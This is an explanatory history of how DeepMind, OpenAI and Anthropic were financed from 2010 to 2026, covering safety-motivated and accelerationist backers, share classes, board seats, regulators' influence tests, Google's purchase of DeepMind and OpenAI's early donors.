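# Who funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: safety-motivated and accelerationist investors, 2010 to 2026

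## Kinds of investor, and how ownership becomes influence

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit research group, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. A group that had left OpenAI, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021.

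Each lab took early money from people who feared what advanced AI might do, and each later depended on much larger sums from elsewhere. Training costs explain much of this change. In April 2024 Dario Amodei estimated that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and expected that to rise to between $5 billion and $10 billion within two years, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Few people who worry about AI could invest that much. The backers' identities are largely on record, but it is harder to establish whether shared beliefs brought them and the labs together, or how much influence their money bought.

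Five kinds of investor recur in this history. A safety-motivated investor is one who said at the time that they were putting money into an AI company partly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The clearest case is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype. He said he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Much early safety money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to give and work that do the most good. An accelerationist investor argues in public that faster AI development is good and that slowing it does harm. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, fits that description.

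A conventional investor is a venture, growth or asset management fund that invests for returns and takes no public position on the pace of AI. A strategic investor is a company, usually a supplier of cloud computing or chips, that invests in a lab it also does business with. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are strategic investors. A sovereign fund is a state-owned investment fund that may pursue the state's aims as well as returns. These definitions are based on what investors do and say in public, so a fund whose partners privately worry about AI risk but never mention it counts as conventional.

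### The accelerationist case and the safety case

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that nearly everything people value depends on economic growth, and that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, because population and natural resources can supply it only up to a point. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture about 2% of the value they create, which would mean that most of the good a profit-seeking company does goes to strangers. He thinks AI matters more than other technologies because intelligence helps with every other problem, including medicine. He therefore calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody delayed or stopped it, "a form of murder". He offers nuclear power as a warning, because he thinks excessive precaution held it back and did enormous harm. He lists "existential risk", the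 term safety writers use for threats to humanity's survival, among the names that he says a long campaign against technology has gone by.

The manifesto's "patron saints" include Beff Jezos and bayeslord, two pseudonymous Twitter users who are leading voices of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Beff announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022. He explained in a recorded conversation, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), that the name was partly a joke at effective altruism's expense. Beff Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) argues from physics that matter tends to settle into forms that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and companies are successive cases. It describes capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whatever proves useful. The notes also argue that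 regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that their rules remove the variety that adaptation needs. Andreessen insists that the machines work for people, but Beff claims no particular allegiance to biological life. One reader replied beneath the notes that a tendency of the universe is no reason to help it along, any more than a doctor should let a cancer take its natural course.

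The argument for AI safety starts from the difficulty of controlling AI systems. Engineers train a modern AI system and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so it can pass its tests and still pursue something its makers did not intend. The damage from a chatbot is limited and its makers can try again, but they might get no second attempt with a system more capable than any person or institution, and the worst outcome is human extinction. According to Semafor, Tallinn was a sceptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to press this argument.

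On this view, competition makes the problem worse, since a lab that stops to test may lose ground to one that carries on. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Tallinn came to favour a legal cap on the computing power used in training. The usual answer to the objection that delay costs lives is that extinction would eliminate the benefits of AI that delay only postpones, so even a modest chance of disaster can justify waiting if the time is put to use. Semafor's reporter thought language models might never lead to a lethal superintelligence and that, if they did, regulation probably could not stop it.

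A contributor to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that accelerationists and people motivated by safety differ mainly over whether markets alone keep AI aligned, that is, directed at what people want. Someone who thinks they do has little reason to fear a race between labs, while someone who doubts it sees the race as a large part of the danger. Both can believe that AI will be powerful, and both might buy shares in the same lab, one to speed it up and the other to steer it, so buying shares is poor evidence of which view an investor holds.

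The labels are also partly retrospective. Nobody called themselves e/acc before 2022, eight years after Google bought DeepMind. People's positions change too. Peter Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early days, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, took an early stake in DeepMind, but he later became a public critic of people who want to slow technology down. Musk helped to start OpenAI, then in 2023 signed the pause letter and launched a competing lab, xAI. Any label should therefore come with a date and preferably the person's own words from that date.

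### What an investor gets for the money

A startup raises money in rounds, creating new shares each time and selling them at an agreed price. Typically one investor leads the round by negotiating the terms and the others invest on the same terms, as Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) explain in their study of venture capital contracts. (In a secondary sale, by contrast, one holder sells existing shares to another and the company receives nothing.)

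When a company issues new shares, existing holdings become a smaller percentage of the company, an effect called dilution. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and agrees with new investors that it is worth $400 million before their money arrives. They pay $100 million for 25 million new shares, at $4 each. The post-money valuation, which is the company's value just after the round, including the new money, is $500 million. The new investors own 25 million of the 125 million shares, or 20%. A holder of 10 million old shares had 10% of the company and now has 8%. In general, if new shares make up a fraction *f* of the enlarged company, a holding of *s* falls to *s*(1 − *f*).

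The 8% is still worth $40 million, the same as the 10% was before, so the holder has lost influence but no money. Three such rounds would cut 10% to about 5%. To stay at 10%, the holder would have to buy a tenth of every round, which costs $10 million in this example and $1 billion when the company raises $10 billion. Tallinn's investments came to over $100 million by 2023, spread across more than 100 startups, which is too little to keep a constant share of a frontier lab for long.

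An investor's percentage stake measures its claim on profits, and its other rights need not be in proportion. Kaplan and Stromberg read the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The contracts allotted profits, votes, board seats and the proceeds of a liquidation separately, and often made them depend on the company's results. Investors generally took full control if the company did badly, and kept their claim on profits but gave up most of their control if it did very well. These were small companies, with a median of $4.5 million committed per round. A lab raising billions may agree to quite different terms with its investors, but they can divide the same rights.

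Anthropic has separated votes from claims on profits to an unusual degree. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before listing on the stock market, Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic partners, have the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. Three further classes carry votes of some kind but no claim on profits. Class T gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, the power to elect a majority of the board. A single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Class E, which goes to employees other than the founders, carries a vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Lichtenberg (2026),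 in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company at the listing and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N. Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

A board hires and dismisses the top managers and approves strategy, so one seat can give an investor more influence than a large block of votes. A board observer attends meetings but can't vote, so the role mainly provides information. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until 2024, according to the FTC, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Investors can also act through someone they trust. Tallinn took no seat at Anthropic and instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with effective altruist principles, as someone who would represent his worries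 well. Vetoes are narrower and let an investor block specified decisions, such as a sale of the company. The law firm Macfarlanes says Microsoft's vetoes at OpenAI were the kind financial investors typically hold.

Investors can also gain influence through the conditions on their money. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Nolan 2026). An investor that still holds three-quarters of a promised sum has some leverage, particularly if the milestones leave room for judgement. Other investments start as convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares on agreed conditions. Amazon's notes can convert only while its stake in Anthropic is at or below 12%, a limit that Amazon chose not to waive for the listing.

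Supply contracts may give investors the most influence. The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and found that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. According to public figures the staff collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company reasoned in its internal papers that it risked little, because it could use or resell the computers if the lab failed. At least one contract also effectively stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own before offering it on the partner's cloud, which is more control over a product launch than a shareholder vote gives.

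Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has tried to judge such arrangements as a whole, using a test of "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy in the market without controlling it. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists possible sources: enough votes to block special resolutions, board representation, supply relationships, and financial dependence, as when a lender could threaten to withdraw a loan. A company may also drop a plan because it expects a conflict with the investor, which would leave little evidence. The CMA found no material influence by Google over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board rights, but it had a right to consult with and advise management, as did some other investors.

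The CMA reached a different conclusion about OpenAI. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it found that Microsoft had not moved from influence to actual control, but accepted that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence", as quoted in Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe*. Macfarlanes reads this influence as going well beyond Microsoft's few formal rights. Each decision reflects the circumstances when it was made. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has since committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, and the CMA might judge a dependence of that size differently today.

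### Testing for ideological choice

A lab that says it chose its backers for their values may be telling the truth, or it may have had only one offer. The most direct evidence that values affected its choice is that it turned down money on good terms because of who was offering it. But most refusals happen in private, and the people who report them usually have an interest in how the story sounds.

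A lab can also show a preference by accepting worse terms from the backer it likes. Say it needs $100 million, and one investor offers it at a post-money valuation of $500 million while another offers it at $625 million. The first would take 20% of the company and the second 16%. Founders who choose the first give up an extra four percentage points of the company, but not necessarily for ideological reasons. The second investor may have wanted a board seat, or the first may have offered scarce chips or a faster closing, so a fair comparison has to include all the terms, not just the valuations.

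Neither kind of evidence means much unless the founder could have raised money elsewhere. If only one investor was willing, accepting the money is not evidence of conviction, even if the founder and investor shared opinions. An AI company with no product had few possible investors in 2010, while a lab with billions in revenue could choose among funds in 2026, so the same decision can be stronger evidence of conviction in the later year.

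The reverse test is whether investors refused a lab because of its views. An investor who finds talk of extinction absurd, or who dislikes a company that may put its mission ahead of profit, can stay away or, perhaps more often, bid less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, could lead some investors to discount its stock. The lab's principles would then lower its valuation even if no investor refused to buy. Such a discount is hard to separate from one caused by ordinary doubts about revenue or cost, and an investor who passed on a lab for financial reasons may later prefer to remember a disagreement about ideas.

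## DeepMind, 2010 to 2014, and its dependence on Google afterwards

DeepMind's founders had almost no choice of investor in 2010. They proposed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, when AI programs could not yet recognise a cat in a photograph. Demis Hassabis already knew how hard it was to raise money in London, having tried in the late 1990s for a video game company, Elixir. One self-described venture capitalist bought him lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. Sebastian Mallaby, author of the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, tells the story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so the motives in his account are largely the ones Hassabis remembers.

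### The first round

Shane Legg was DeepMind's link to California. He had popularised the term AGI and knew the small circle of people who took the idea seriously, including Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Mallaby, as retold by the blogger millicosm in *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers in transformative AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, which organised the Summit.

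Because Thiel had been a strong chess player, Hassabis began by talking to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis pitched the company there. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested $2 million for half of DeepMind, a post-money valuation of $4 million. Mallaby considers the price absurdly low and says Hassabis had no backup plan, so the founders' acceptance isn't evidence that they chose Thiel for his opinions.

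Thiel's side of the decision is more informative, since he could have put the money elsewhere. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm and an early member of the PayPal team, pushed the investment through. Nosek had championed the firm's investment in Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was looking for another founder like Musk. Thiel was interested but kept more distance. He told Mallaby that people like Hassabis have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was the one that would build AGI. Hassabis would have stayed at a university if one had let him do it there. Venture capitalists like such people because they don't give up.

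*Book review*, a LessWrong review of the biography, adds that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. None of these reasons concerns the danger of AI or the benefits of developing it faster. People who thought hard about superintelligence made the introduction, but Founders Fund seems to have judged Hassabis much as it would have judged the founder of a rocket company.

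DeepMind's location in London was the main obstacle to the investment. Hassabis later told an audience that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and doubted that anyone could build a big technology company away from Silicon Valley, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Nosek answered his partners by promising to fly to London for board meetings. Most venture partnerships vote on each investment, but Thiel thought that voting favored companies nobody objected to, while the profits came from a few improbable bets. He let individual partners act on strong conviction, so Nosek could push through a $2 million investment in a company that baffled his colleagues.

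### Why the money ran short

As the sums grew in the second and third rounds (Series B and Series C), the other partners at Founders Fund began to ask what DeepMind's product would be. Hassabis thought the question showed that they had not understood him, because he expected AGI to change every product. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek came back excited from each London board meeting and argued with colleagues who had not been there. Nosek also kept assuring Hassabis that the firm would lead the next round.

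According to *Book review*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest further in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer accepts the first reason but finds the second bizarre. Two events that year make the second reason look less odd. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto produced AlexNet, an image recognition program that set off a race to hire neural network researchers. Google also tried and failed to buy DeepMind, according to a Forbes report cited by Daily Research News. Google's interest gave an investor who wanted ideas that others dismissed a reason to look elsewhere.

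Mallaby has given differing accounts of how far Founders Fund withdrew. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he agreed with his interviewer that the partners eventually stopped investing. He told Ferriss that the firm pulled out of leading Series C at the last minute but still put some money in. The second account is more specific and probably closer to what happened. Even if the firm did invest, losing it as lead investor would have seriously hurt DeepMind, which would have had to find someone new to set a price.

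Jaan Tallinn has said that his fund invested in the second and third rounds, but not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Horizons Ventures, the Hong Kong firm of the billionaire Li Ka-shing, also invested, as did Musk, who met Hassabis through their shared backer. But DeepMind was hiring quickly in a field where salaries were rising fast, and it had nothing to sell. According to millicosm, Hassabis spent half his time in California trying to raise money, and hated it.

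### Who owned the company

British companies must file lists of their shareholders, so DeepMind's ownership is better documented than that of most startups. The figures below come from one of the company's annual returns, as reported in a Business Insider analysis republished by Pulse. The last column shows what each holding would have been worth if Google paid $650 million, divided equally among all shares.

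| Holder | Shares | Percentage | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| All others | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $252 million |
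| Total | 16,406,358 | 100% | $650 million |

DeepMind's three founders together held 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%, about 549,000 more than Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. They may also have held options, which a count of shares would not include. The article opens by claiming that Thiel's fund owned more shares than all three founders, which is true only if it means more than any one of them. The claim has often been repeated since.

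The percentages may have been slightly different by the time of the sale. DeepMind's last annual return before the sale, filed with Companies House, Britain's company register, lists the shareholders as of 23 September 2013. DeepMind issued more shares on 2 December and changed the rights attached to some of its shares later that month. If the published figures come from the September return, any shareholder who bought nothing in December held a slightly smaller percentage by January.

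Founders Fund's stake fell from 50% after the first round to 27.4% by the end, as DeepMind issued new shares. If the firm had bought none of them, the new shares would have made up 45% of the company. It did buy some, so its original shares must have been diluted to less than 27.4%. It was still the largest single shareholder, and on these figures its first $2 million was an extremely good investment.

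Board seats were not proportional to shares. The holder of 27% and the holder of about 1% had one seat each. The register records Nosek's appointment as a director in a filing of April 2011 and Tallinn's in one of 27 January 2012. Companies House received notice of a share issue dated 28 December 2011 on the same day as Tallinn's appointment, which fits his recollection that he invested in the second round. Tallinn had wanted to displace less careful investors. He held very little of the company, but he could question its managers directly and see its plans.

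A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that the founders "always held a board majority". That fits the board of early 2012, when Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn became directors in the same batch of filings and founders held three of the five seats. It is harder to reconcile with the 2011 filings, which list Hassabis, Nosek and a third man, David Gammon, as directors, and Suleyman as company secretary, a post that carries no board vote. Hassabis may have had extra votes under the company's articles or counted on Gammon's support. In either case, nothing suggests that Founders Fund could have forced a decision on the founders by itself. It could influence them mainly by declining to fund the next round, and it used that power.

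### The sale to Google

By 2013 several buyers were interested. The father of Google co-founder Larry Page had done academic work on early AI, and according to *Book review*, Musk may have prompted the purchase by boasting to Page about his own stake in DeepMind. Hassabis was not keen to join Google, but he wanted to stop raising money and do research, which selling to a rich company would let him do.

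Facebook offered more money than Google. Hassabis went to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, partly to have an alternative and partly to hurry Google along. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI and promised to make it central to Facebook. After about an hour Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see AI as fundamentally different from other promising technologies, and continued with Google.

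Hassabis's refusal of Facebook's higher offer is the closest DeepMind's history comes to a founder turning down more money because of the buyer's beliefs. The belief at issue was that AI mattered more than anything else. Safety-motivated and accelerationist investors share that belief, so the refusal is weak evidence of where Hassabis stood between them. The story also comes from Hassabis, who, by Mallaby's account, did not much like Zuckerberg to begin with. Google had other attractions, especially its computers, so Facebook's offer was not necessarily better overall.

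Musk also tried to buy the company. He and Hassabis had once compared their ambitions, and Musk argued that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a capable enough AI could build its own rocket and follow the colonists. Musk then said that he wanted to do AI too. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI rather than for the return. By that account he was a safety-motivated investor, but he gave it after Google had bought DeepMind. Mallaby gives more weight to Musk's wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century.

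Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. *Book review* adds that it was doubtful whether Musk could raise enough money without Thiel's support, and that accounts conflict over whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more autonomy. If Musk's concern about AI was sincere, Hassabis chose access to data centres over a bidder who shared his fear of the technology. Page, a co-founder of Google, did not share that fear, and angered Musk by calling it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

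Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It confirmed the sale but declined to give details, Daily Research News reported, and published figures for the price vary. Early estimates ran from $400 million to $500 million, while City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave the price in pounds. Mallaby also gives £400 million, which he converts to $658 million and elsewhere rounds to $650 million. Robohub's *Google adds to DeepMind, acquiring 2 UK startups* (2014) gives $643 million, which is what £400 million was worth at the October 2014 exchange rate. Pulse gives $600 million and converts it to £463 million, at the weaker pound of a few years later. Most of the higher figures therefore look like a single price of about £400 million converted at different exchange rates. The lowest estimate, $400 million, may be the same number with the wrong currency sign, or it may have been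 a guess by someone outside the deal.

Critics in London have long complained that Britain let its best AI company go too cheaply. Mallaby replies that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the ten years after the sale, and that most of the talent stayed in London. This is a good argument that London benefited, but a weaker one that the price was fair, because Google was funding a company it owned and kept the results.

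*Book review* raises a different objection, that DeepMind could perhaps have stayed independent, since OpenAI and Anthropic later managed, with difficulty, to raise enough money as independent labs. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, because both labs raised their largest sums after it had started to become clear what language models could do, and both relied heavily on cloud companies. In 2013 DeepMind could show investors a program that played Atari games, and its largest shareholder had just declined to lead a funding round.

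Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 removed every outside shareholder, so neither the safety-motivated nor the accelerationist investors had any votes afterwards. Thiel, whose later views would now place him with the accelerationists, had held more than a quarter of the company through his firm. Investors who had declared worries about AI had held roughly 4% in total, including Musk's shares and Tallinn's stake of about 1%. The company register records the end of Hassabis's directorship in a filing of 3 February, a few days after a new director, Daniel Brunton, was appointed. Hassabis continued to run the lab as a Google employee.

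### The ethics board

The founders had tried to keep by contract the control they were giving up by selling their shares. Hassabis did not fully trust Google with what might become the most powerful technology in history, and he doubted that such a large organisation would make good decisions quickly. He asked for an oversight committee to ensure that Google used AI safely and ethically. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google on this. In 2015 he said that a ban on military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology had been a condition of the sale.

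In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. On paper this was a major concession, since it separated ownership of the company from control of what could be its most valuable product. But AGI did not yet exist, so Google had to give up nothing in the meantime, and the two sides could easily disagree later about whether a given system counted as AGI.

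The committee met at SpaceX in 2015. Hassabis had invited Musk, partly to soothe his feelings about the failed bid, and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, also came. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were backing a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis believed they had used what they learned to double-cross him.

His anger was partly strategic. He had hoped that the best researchers would work together on a single careful project, something like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would need to hurry. An oversight board with outside members suited that plan only as long as the outsiders had no project of their own. Any such board would have had this problem, because the people rich and interested enough to be useful overseers of AGI were also the people most able to fund a competitor. Google never published a list of the board's members, and millicosm calls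 the whole scheme a complete failure.

### Project Mario

From 2015 DeepMind's leaders tried to regain some independence, in an effort codenamed Project Mario. Google was reorganising that year under a new parent company, Alphabet, which made a separate legal structure for DeepMind seem possible. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders' proposals had included a legal form used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they expected to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks with Google had ended, and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

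The founders had little to bargain with. Google owned all the shares, so they could not outvote it or block its decisions. They could threaten to leave and take researchers with them, but they would have lost access to Google's computers, which were the reason they had chosen Google over Musk.

DeepMind's growing need for money made independence from Google harder each year. It lost £54.3 million in 2015, including £44.3 million in payroll and related costs, according to Pulse. That loss was about 40 times what Founders Fund had paid for half the company, and Mallaby's average of nearly $1 billion a year implies that spending rose steeply afterwards. Published losses may also leave out some of the computing that Google provided. An independent DeepMind would have needed Google to keep funding a lab it no longer controlled, or outside investors to replace that money. A pledge of $1 billion,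 enormous by philanthropic standards, would have covered roughly one year. Hassabis had sold the company partly to escape fundraising, and independence would have required him to do it again on a far larger scale.

Changes at Google probably hurt as well. Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, had best understood the ambitions of DeepMind's founders, but they gradually withdrew from running the company. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who comes across in the book as short-sighted about AI. Pichai kept DeepMind, though a sceptical chief executive might have been glad to let an expensive lab go. This suggests that he valued it more than the book implies, or at least saw no gain in giving up something Google had already paid for.

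The argument for keeping DeepMind separate weakened further after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because Google now needed DeepMind's researchers for its own products. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the combined organisation, which gave him more staff and computing power, but the lab lost its remaining separation from Google. Millicosm argues that Hassabis was never very interested in language models, and blames him more than Google for the lab's later difficulties.

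In August 2026 Alphabet made Hassabis chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of the whole group, and put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of the lab, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Hassabis said that AGI was close and that giving up daily management would let him concentrate on its wider development. The change followed delays to Google's models and the departure of several prominent staff, Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

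## OpenAI, 2015 to 2020: donors, a cap on profits and Microsoft

OpenAI, the rival that Musk and Hoffman were backing by the end of 2015, was a nonprofit, so no company could buy it as Google had bought DeepMind. It had no shareholders, and its donors got no share of any profits and no vote unless they also sat on the board. Its founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, according to a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against the company (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs. The other founders were Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had helped build AlexNet.

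### The billion-dollar pledge

According to a list of trial exhibits in The Verge (2026), Altman told Musk in June 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and proposed that the two of them govern the lab with Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main funder of Open Philanthropy.

The donors that OpenAI named on December 11, 2015 were a more mixed group. The individuals were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator. The organisations were Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm. OpenAI said that together they had committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years (announcement republished by the Future of Life Institute,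 2015).

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever the others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its first long reply to his accusations.

OpenAI received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, or 13% of what it had announced. OpenAI (2025) reported this total from its tax filings in a motion asking the court to rule against Musk without a trial. The public copy omits the breakdown by donor, so it does not show whether Thiel or Infosys, for example, ever paid anything. The announcement set no dates for payment, and OpenAI needed donations less once it could sell shares in its profits, so the shortfall was not necessarily a broken promise.

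Musk gave about $38 million, according to the court, including $12.7 million for office rent. The remaining $25 million or so was cash, equal to five of the quarterly $5 million payments he made in 2016 and 2017. Other donors gave about $95 million in total, consistent with OpenAI's statement that they contributed more than $90 million.

Much of that $95 million seems to have come late. In November 2017 Musk complained that he was providing 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing, according to Brockman's meeting notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). If Musk was right, OpenAI had received about $36 million in cash by then, only $11 million of it from others. Open Philanthropy had promised $10 million for that year alone, so the other donors on the 2015 list may have given almost nothing in the first two years. But Musk was arguing that donations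 could never pay for AGI, so he had a reason to make the other donors look bad.

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Among donations to the three labs, this is the clearest case of a safety-motivated donor getting a board vote in return for its money. OpenAI had asked only for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general funding and a partnership in which Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

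Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the research its money would pay for. It wanted to be close to a company or lab that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed leading researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It thought that working closely with one of them would increase safety research inside the lab and make the subject more respectable elsewhere. Google already owned DeepMind, so only OpenAI had an independent board that a donor could join.

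Open Philanthropy chose the size of the grant because it thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would in that case probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. It was usually reluctant to provide too much of any organisation's budget, but it noted that OpenAI had other large sources of money. The grant was 3% of the announced $1 billion but nearly 23% of the donations that OpenAI had received by the end of 2020.

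Shared beliefs mattered to Open Philanthropy, which could expect no profit from its gift. It described OpenAI's leaders as highly aligned with its own values, but did not agree with everything they had said. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a good way to reduce risk, but that labs might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view, though Open Philanthropy thought the two might disagree again.

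The two organisations also had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.) These ties probably helped Karnofsky understand the lab better than most directors do, but they also made it harder for him to judge it as an outsider would.

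Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. By March 2019 he was one of eight directors, so he could try to persuade the others but could not block a decision alone. Open Philanthropy also had leverage because it could choose whether to renew its grant after three years. By the time that decision was due in 2020, Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy had lost most of that leverage as a result.

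### The argument over money and control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to doubt that donations could be enough. In June Sutskever told Musk that researchers had recently learned to spread a single experiment across hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. Before that, a large company could run more experiments than a university but not much bigger ones, so a small lab could compete. The change made the smallest competitive cluster of computers 10 to 100 times larger.

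OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The company chose them to help its case against Musk, but the court order quotes other messages and notes that are less favorable to OpenAI.

In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Donors could have covered that, but he expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially, and thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. $10 billion is 75 times the total donations OpenAI had received by 2020.

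The founders first discussed combining OpenAI with Cerebras, a startup designing AI chips, and that discussion led to one about OpenAI's legal structure. Musk had preferred an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it as early as November 2015, and in July 2017 he told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. In August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step.

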